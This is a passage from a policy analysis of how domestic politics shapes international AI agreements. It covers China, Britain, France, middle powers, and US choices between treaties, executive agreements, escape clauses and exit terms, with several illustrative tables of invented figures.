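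Weeks tested the argument on military disputes since 1946 by measuring how often the threatened country responded with military moves of its own. If audience costs made democratic threats more believable, fewer countries should have resisted them. But democracies had no clear advantage over most kinds of autocracy, including single-party states. They did have an advantage over some others, including personalist regimes, where the ruler controls the security services and other officials' careers. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser later objected that many disputes in such data involve no real threat, so the result is less firm than it looks.

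China has usually counted as a single-party state, but Xi has moved it towards personal rule. The legislature abolished the presidential term limit under him, and he has purged senior generals. The more power Xi holds personally, the harder it is for his colleagues to act together against him, and the less he risks by signing an AI agreement they dislike. Other countries also have less reason to trust his promise to comply. If nobody in Beijing could punish Xi for breaking a cap on training runs, Washington would have to rely almost entirely on verification.

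Chinese leaders can also face risks from ordinary citizens. In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss studied when the Chinese government lets nationalists protest against foreign countries. It allowed large demonstrations in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after a US spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Protests can turn against the government itself, and they become harder to stop as they grow. Weiss argued that Beijing can therefore allow them to show foreign governments that giving way would be politically risky, or prevent them to show that it wants to settle.

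Chinese citizens seem unlikely to protest against a limit on training runs, but they might protest against American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, because Chinese schools teach children about the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the nineteenth century. Beijing could use public anger to resist inspections, much as Willy Brandt used West German industry's worries to get better nuclear safeguards.

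The government can also defend restraint. In survey experiments on China's territorial disputes, published in 2019, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that people disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force, but approved more of restraint when officials linked it to future success. Xi might likewise present a limit on AI as a pause that gives China time to catch up.

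### What is known of Chinese views

Chinese officials publicly support international rules for AI. Xi has called for human control of it, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. But officials rarely contradict the leader in public, so their stated support is a poor guide to what they would accept. The evidence is weakest on the people who matter most to Xi's political survival. Outsiders have no reliable account of how Politburo members, generals or security chiefs view a binding limit.

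Chinese security officials would probably see some proposals for verifying an AI agreement as a way for Americans to spy on or disable Chinese computers. These proposals rely on features similar to the location tracking that some in Washington want on exported chips. China's internet regulator cited calls for such tracking when it summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips.

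Chatham House, a London research institute, concludes that China "cannot accept" verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This is the institute's judgement rather than a stated Chinese position, and it would not rule out simpler checks such as counting chips. Some leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so inspecting those weights would reveal nothing secret. Beijing would probably worry more about inspectors seeing training methods, military work in the same buildings, and records of chips obtained in breach of American export controls.

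Chinese companies have less freedom to oppose their government than American companies do. In 2020 regulators halted Ant Group's record share sale days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. Companies can still lobby in private, and the army might be receptive to a warning that a cap would make the American lead permanent. But Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, joined Western companies in signing voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, though this does not show that it would accept inspections.

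The evidence about the public is better. Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey preferred national AI rules to international ones. But people in a one-party state may give pollsters the answer that seems safest, and none of the surveys described an agreement with the United States.

### How the Council of Europe avoided its likeliest opponents

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is binding, but its negotiators left out much of what might have made it politically dangerous. The text was adopted on 17 May 2024 after 18 months of talks. The United States, Japan and Israel took part alongside European governments, and 68 civil society and industry representatives joined the deliberations. Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the EU and the United States shaped most of the substance, and that the drafting committee excluded non-governmental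 organisations at Washington's request.

The main dispute was over whether the convention should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to cover both the public and private sectors, as the EU's AI Act does. The United States and its non-European allies wanted governments to be able to leave companies out. Under the compromise, a government can either apply the convention's provisions to companies directly or use other measures to meet its obligations. Javadi thinks the United States might have left the talks if governments had not been given this choice. The choice, along with the convention's exemption for AI used for national security, removed most of the reasons that companies and security officials might have had to fight ratification.

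European governments had companies of their own to protect. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France reversed its position on the AI Act. France had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation of them. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former minister and a founding member of Emmanuel Macron's party, warned that the costs of complying with the act "could kill Mistral". Macron had supported start-ups for years, so the timing doesn't prove that Mistral changed the policy, but O's background shows how close a single company can be to a European leader.

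Ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention has been slow. The EU ratified it in May 2026, but this doesn't count towards the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members, because the EU isn't a member. The United States signed in September 2024, under Joe Biden, but the Senate has not voted on it. Most of the convention's principles resemble law that EU countries already have, so European voters have little reason to notice whether their government ratifies it.

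### Why Britain refused in 2025

In February 2025 Macron hosted an AI summit in Paris. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a non-binding statement in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

Keir Starmer's government said it agreed with much of the statement, but objected that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. At the summit, US Vice President JD Vance had criticised "hand-wringing about safety". British officials denied that they were following the Americans, but critics suspected they were, because Britain wanted American investment and good trade relations with the new Trump administration. Chatham House observes that the British government had promised to regulate AI, but concentrated instead on attracting American investment and aligning its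 business environment with America's.

The official explanation has some support. Soon after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, as Kraus notes, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. These changes fit a real preference for security over the broader social aims of the Paris statement, but they would also have pleased the Trump administration, which disliked those aims.

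Britain's earlier behaviour makes American influence more plausible. Starmer's government signed the Council of Europe's binding AI convention in September 2024, when Biden was president and the United States was signing too, so it evidently had no general objection to international commitments on AI. Without internal papers, nobody can say how much each motive mattered, but both explanations concern ministers' plans for security and the economy, and neither suggests that Starmer expected voters to punish him for signing.

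### Britain's return under Burnham

By November 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who took a different approach. On 30 November he called for international agreement on four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under these, people must be able to control AI and tell when it is going wrong, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and the technology must stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027.

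Burnham had domestic reasons to raise the subject. Hackers had recently attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI. International rules are easier to defend when voters can connect them to their pensions than when they concern only how AI models are trained. Leading on AI safety also suits Britain because other governments want the expertise of its AI Security Institute. But the compact has no agreed text, so companies don't yet know what they might have to oppose.

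### Declarations by middle powers

Many smaller governments have endorsed international oversight of AI. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway started an appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On its first day it had signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan. The signatories called for mandatory testing before companies release new models. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

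This is a bold request, but most of the signers would bear little of the burden. Kenya's president, William Ruto, was asking for tests on models that American and Chinese companies build, and no Kenyan developer stood to lose its lead.

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November. They promised common methods for evaluating frontier models, alerts about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. Developers also agreed to have ways to shut down their models and to support independent testing "where appropriate". Governments and developers would publish only "non-sensitive" findings, which makes it hard to accuse anyone of giving away secrets.

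Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration first, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The list of signatories stayed open. The Dutch government's version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted on Government.nl the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list, and "verification" to the areas that need urgent results. The British Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) mentions Burnham's part in the meeting but does not mention a signature.

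Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak. That weakness probably helped Macron bring in Mistral, whose co-founder had fought much stricter rules three years earlier. Macron also had little to fear from voters, since the French constitution bars him from standing again in 2027.

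Macron wants France to compete as well as regulate. At the UN in September, he said every region should have its own computing power and language models, and the ability to audit the systems it uses, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A leader with both aims can comfortably support audits, but would find it much harder to support a cap on training runs if French companies were still trying to catch up.

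### The UN proposal and what small states want

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes a modest starting point of agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that companies must also be accountable. His term ends in December 2026, so a successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.

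Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, used the summit to argue for access to AI as well as control of it. She said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of advanced chips that poorer countries could share. Hosting the summit gave Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, a prominent place in the debate. The summit called for investment but did not oblige anyone to supply the chips.

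Some middle powers have obtained more practical benefits from working with Britain. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, coordinated testing and possible staff exchanges. Its *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out an understanding on computing power, defence and AI security, reached three days after both countries' leaders took part in the Paris Call. Neither arrangement was necessarily a reward for signing a declaration, and Canada's renewed an existing partnership. But both show that a government can gain useful knowledge about AI without leading the field.

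The main risk for these leaders comes from abroad. Most countries depend on American or Chinese technology, and Chatham House argues that anxiety about losing access to it has made middle powers less willing to support strict rules. Kraus notes that in February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign measures, such as digital taxes, that harm American companies. If an AI agreement led to tariffs, a leader could lose support among exporters and workers who had no opinion on AI.

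An agreement could also leave smaller countries permanently behind. Opponents might compare it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Mottley's emphasis on access partly answers this complaint. Leaders would probably find it easier to defend an agreement to voters if it gave their country shared chips or a guaranteed right to use advanced models, rather than only limits.

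Smaller states could go ahead without the great powers. Javadi, writing in 2024, thought a strict UN treaty that the United States and China refused to join was more plausible than a weak one that everybody signed, and preferred a binding treaty with fewer members, which could expand later, to none. For a country without frontier developers, joining such a treaty would probably be politically safe because it would change little at home. But the treaty would not slow the companies that most worry its members.

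### How the risks compare

The table gives rough judgements, based partly on analogy.

| | China | Britain and France | States without leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove the leader | Senior party and military figures, if they can act together | Voters; in Britain, also the governing party's members of parliament | Voters or parliament in democracies; the ruling family or army in some others |
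| Who loses from an agreement | Developers, the army and security agencies | Developers, investors and ministries that want growth | Data centre owners, and exporters if a great power retaliates |
| How credible the charge of leaked secrets is | High for military work and training methods, low for published weights | High if inspectors enter leading laboratories | Low, except where foreign companies keep models |
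| What the leader gains | Equal status with the United States, and perhaps limits on its lead | Standing, and influence over standards | Standing, information and possibly computing power |

The exception for foreign companies matters in countries that host large data centres. The United Arab Emirates, whose foreign minister endorsed the September appeal, is building some of the world's largest with American partners. If an agreement sent inspectors there, the secrets at risk would be mostly American, and the Emirati government could face complaints from Washington as well as from the companies.

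## How agreements can reduce the risk to leaders and outlast them

Besides offering side payments and managed access, leaders can reduce their political risk through an agreement's legal form, timetable and exit rules. But with most of these choices, the terms that make an agreement safer for the current leader to join often make it easier for the next leader to drop.

### Treaty or executive agreement

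A US president who uses an executive agreement doesn't need the votes of 67 senators, so hawks and partisans in the Senate lose most of their power to block the deal or demand concessions for it. But the Senate may pressure the president into using a treaty instead. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* mentions SALT II, which the White House first intended to conclude without a treaty, until the Senate pressed for one.

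Executive agreements also seem to end sooner than treaties. Nyarko studied 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012, about 5% of them treaties in the American sense. Nyarko counted an agreement as over once the State Department dropped it from its annual list of treaties in force, and used a Cox model that controlled for the subject, the partner country, the signing president and that president's strength in the Senate.

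Nyarko estimates that a typical agreement signed in 1982 had a 15% chance of breaking down by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time and are higher than the true probabilities. Converting them gives about 14% and 39%, close to the 14% and 40% that Nyarko reports from the survival curves. Either way, the executive agreement was roughly three times as likely to end.

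Treaties may last because of which promises presidents choose to put in them, rather than because of their legal form. The political scientist Lisa Martin argues that winning two-thirds of the Senate takes so much political effort that presidents attempt it mainly for promises they intend to keep. If so, calling a shaky AI deal a treaty wouldn't make it durable. Nyarko found some support for Martin's argument. Treaties had a 73% lower hazard of ending than executive agreements when the president was weak in the Senate, and a 69% lower hazard when the president was strong. The difference between the two figures is small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary.

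The data have other limits. An agreement that expires on schedule counts as a breakdown, and one that both sides ignore can stay on the list. The "typical" agreement in the estimate is a Reagan-era defence agreement with Mexico, which is a poor guide to a cap on AI training agreed with China. Nyarko also couldn't separate agreements that Congress had authorised from those resting on the president's own powers. The gap remained when Nyarko removed the shortest-lived tenth of executive agreements, assuming these were the purely presidential ones.

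The legal scholar Oona Hathaway takes the opposite view, that agreements approved by both houses of Congress are more reliable than treaties. She argues that a president can usually withdraw from a treaty without Congress's approval, but would find it harder to leave an agreement that Congress had written into law.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether Senate approval helps agreements last. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences almost unanimously, and it lasted thirty years, but George W. Bush then withdrew without asking Congress. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without a Senate vote in 2016, and the United States has since left, rejoined and left again. Buisseret and Bernhardt, in *Re-election and Renegotiation*, list Paris and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran among the agreements that later governments might not honour.

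### Early involvement and private talks

A leader who needs legislators' votes can involve some of them before signing. In 1945 Senators Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg helped negotiate the United Nations Charter, and the Senate approved it by 89 votes to 2. The charter was popular, so the senators' involvement doesn't explain the whole margin. Legislators who helped write an agreement can't easily complain that nobody consulted them, and they can warn negotiators which terms their colleagues will reject. Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol despite that kind of warning from the Senate.

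The most useful legislators to include in talks on an AI agreement would be hawks with access to classified intelligence, but inviting them is risky. They can start asking for concessions earlier, and a senator who walks out in protest may do more damage than one who never took part.

Private negotiation also spares a leader from having to defend proposals that may never reach the final text. Both governments can explore concessions without making public promises that would be politically damaging to break, and opponents have less time to organise. People become angry later, when they learn what their government has accepted, as senators did after Secretary of State Byrnes's Moscow agreement of 1945.

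Negotiating an AI agreement in secret would be especially awkward, because opponents may already suspect the leader of giving secrets away. A reasonable compromise would be to hold the talks in private but brief a few legislators and company engineers, then publish the full text well before any vote.

### Delayed and staged obligations

Delaying an agreement's costs mainly reduces opposition from people who would otherwise bear them immediately. An AI agreement could exempt training runs already under way, or set the first cap above the size of today's largest runs. Developers and their investors would have less to lose at first. But developers would also have time to train as much as possible before the limits tightened, and the leader's successor would have to impose the tighter limits.

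Governments protected the ozone layer in stages. In the Vienna Convention of 1985 they committed mainly to research, and two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to binding limits on harmful chemicals. Finke thinks AI develops too fast for research to come first, and proposes starting with a cap on computing power and deciding later when to relax it. A leader who accepted this plan couldn't offer companies years to prepare, but could tell them that the cap was meant to be temporary.

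### Escape clauses

An escape clause allows a country to suspend some obligations temporarily without breaking the agreement. Nearly all trade agreements have one. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why, using a model in which leaders can't predict how much pressure they will face at home. For example, an industry might suddenly lose sales to imports and demand protection. The clause lets a leader yield to the pressure once, accept a penalty and go back to complying.

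The penalty has to be neither too low nor too high. The table uses an invented example to show what a leader who values future cooperation at 5 does as the political gain from breaking the rules rises.

| Gain from breaking the rules this year | No escape clause | Escape costs 2 | Escape costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calm year) | Complies | Complies | Suspends |
| 4 (some pressure) | Complies | Suspends, then returns | Suspends |
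| 7 (crisis) | Leaves for good | Suspends, then returns | Suspends |

With a penalty of 2, the agreement survives the crisis, but the leader also suspends it in a year of moderate pressure when they would otherwise have complied. With a penalty of 0.5, the leader suspends it every year, so the agreement is hardly in effect. With a penalty above 5, suspending the agreement would not be worth the penalty, so the leader would act as if there were no clause.

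Trade history fits the prediction that governments use escape provisions more when the consequences of using them are lighter. Under the main escape clause in the postwar trade rules, a country had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping rules, which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards.

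Arms control agreements seldom allow temporary suspension. Rosendorff and Milner suggest this is because the public and interest groups are less involved, and the armed forces can shape the terms in advance, so leaders face fewer surprises. AI seems closer to trade, because companies will lobby and a new model from abroad could change the politics within weeks. By this reasoning, leaders should want an escape clause in an AI agreement. The clause would also give them an answer to hawks and companies who ask what happens in an emergency.

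But a short suspension could do lasting damage to an AI agreement. A model trained during a six-month suspension still exists when the suspension ends, whereas a government can reverse a tariff increase. The penalty would need to be severe, such as giving up a larger amount of computing power afterwards. An escape clause looks much safer for lesser duties, such as reporting deadlines, than for the cap itself.

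### An exit plan for limits on frontier AI

Finke's proposal of July 2026 is the most detailed treatment of how a limit on frontier AI might end. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model, and that some countries outside the agreement could still become competitors. Finke reviewed eight earlier arms control and environmental agreements (counting the Vienna Convention and its protocol as one) and found that none had specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mostly had rules for how a single country could leave.

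Under the proposal, the cap would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would suggest conditions for relaxing it. These would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. Any member could also leave on four months' notice because of "extraordinary events".

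The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the new one opened.

These terms would help a leader defend joining. Hawks would know that the country could get out quickly if a new rival appeared, and companies would know that the cap might rise. Voters who want AI to slow down but not stop could see the agreement as a pause. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically catch up, but the clause would probably still be worth including to reassure nervous senators.

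The same terms would make it easy for a successor to leave. Each government would presumably decide for itself what counted as an extraordinary event. When Bush left the missile defence treaty, which had a similar clause, he cited the danger of attacks by terrorists and "rogue" states. A president who disliked an AI agreement could probably find a suitable event in any year. A narrower clause could name the event Finke has in mind, the rise of an outside competitor, and require evidence of it.

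Four months' notice is also short. Finke notes that it falls at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 agreements. A longer wait can give voters a say before their country leaves. Under the Paris Agreement, no country could leave until four years after it took effect. President Trump's first withdrawal therefore became final on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Joe Biden, who rejoined within months.

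A hostile successor might be able to end the cap without withdrawing, because it expires after five years unless the members agree on what comes next. The successor could refuse every proposal without breaking a promise, and so might face little political punishment at home. If the agreement took effect in mid-2027, this decision would fall in the middle of the 2032 presidential campaign. Finke warns that a fixed end date gives lobbyists something to organise around, and that developers who expected no renewal could spend the last months preparing to expand.

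On balance, the proposal protects the leader who joins more than it binds that leader's successors. Governments could bind successors more tightly by keeping the cap in place until members agreed to lift it. But American hawks could then object that China had a veto over American AI, and a leader might find that harder to defend than an early end date. Restraint can also continue after an agreement ends. When the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers expired in 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they would go on observing it.

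### What new leaders do with agreements they inherit

Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, studied multilateral treaties since the Cold War, looking at cases where the previous leader had plausibly supported ratification. Ratification became less likely when the new leader relied on different social groups than the previous leader had. A president who signs an AI treaty and leaves ratification to the next government therefore risks that it won't be ratified, particularly if the other party might win.

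Democracies seem to be steadier than other countries in some areas of foreign policy. Michaela Mattes, Brett Ashley Leeds and Royce Carroll found in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (2015) that countries' votes at the United Nations shifted more when a new leader had a different base of support, but that this effect was weaker in democracies. The same holds for military alliances and economic sanctions. In trade, however, democracies are also more likely to change course. An AI agreement would affect both security and commerce, so it is hard to know which pattern it would follow. In China, much would depend on whether Xi's eventual successor relied on the same party and military figures.

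Leaders may even want an agreement that their opponents would abandon. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) models a government that negotiates an environmental treaty before an election. The treaty sets a penalty for breaking it, and each party complies only if it would lose less by complying than from the penalty. In a hypothetical AI version, a dovish party would lose 2 by complying, the median voter 4 and a hawkish party 6.

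| Penalty | Dovish party in office | Hawkish party in office | What the median voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Complies | Complies | No difference between the parties |
| 5 | Complies | Breaks the treaty | Complying, so the dovish party |
| 3 | Complies | Breaks the treaty | Paying the penalty, so the hawkish party |

A penalty of 7 would bind whoever won but give neither party an electoral advantage. A dovish government that wanted to win might choose 5, so that voters had to re-elect it to keep the treaty. A hawkish one might choose 3. Battaglini told Newswise that politicians want a treaty's success to depend on their re-election, and a weak treaty leaves a challenger free to drop it.

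The model depends on voters caring about the treaty. Few Americans based their vote on AI in 2026, so for now the model may describe climate politics better. But if AI became a leading issue, a president might have an electoral reason to avoid binding a successor. Foreign governments could also exploit the election. Melnick and Smith (2023) argue in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* that offers made before a vote can change the domestic contest. China, for example, might time a generous offer to help a candidate it preferred.

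Technology might make it harder for a successor to cheat secretly. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes designing governments' AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. A new leader could still withdraw openly and have the agents changed.

### A president's choice

Suppose a US president with three years left in office has negotiated an agreement with China to cap the largest AI training runs. The president can send it to the Senate as a treaty, which would take a year and might fail, or put it into effect at once as an executive agreement. All the probabilities below are invented, and the example assumes the next president serves four years and decides immediately whether to keep the cap.

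| | Senate treaty | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it takes effect | 50% | 90% |
| Years in force under this president, if it takes effect | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that the next president keeps it | 80% | 50% |
| Expected years in force under this president | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Expected years in force under the next president | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The executive agreement does better in both periods because the treaty may never take effect. This holds even though the next president is much more likely to drop the executive agreement. The treaty would need a 56% chance of Senate approval to match the executive agreement under the next president, and about 87% to match it over all seven years. A president who thinks AI will be far more dangerous in five years than now should give more weight to the later period, and might reasonably choose the treaty if its chance of approval were 60%.

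A treaty and an executive agreement also expose the president to different attacks. A treaty that fails in the Senate is a public defeat, and the side payments needed to avoid one may anger the president's own supporters. The executive agreement avoids that vote, but opponents can say the president bypassed the Senate because the deal couldn't survive scrutiny. The 1961 statute on arms limits might also support their case if the cap covered military AI. China might offer less for a promise it expected to last only three years.

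A third option is to ask both houses of Congress for a law that puts the cap into effect, for instance by requiring a licence for any training run above it. The law would usually need 60 votes in the Senate instead of 67. A later president might be able to leave the agreement with China, but the law would keep binding American companies until Congress repealed it.

Senators would probably refuse to restrain American companies while Chinese ones were free, so they would want the law to lapse if the agreement collapsed. But if the law lapsed whenever the agreement ended, a new president could remove the cap by withdrawing. A law that lapsed only when China broke the agreement or left it first would require a president who wanted to lift the cap to persuade Congress.
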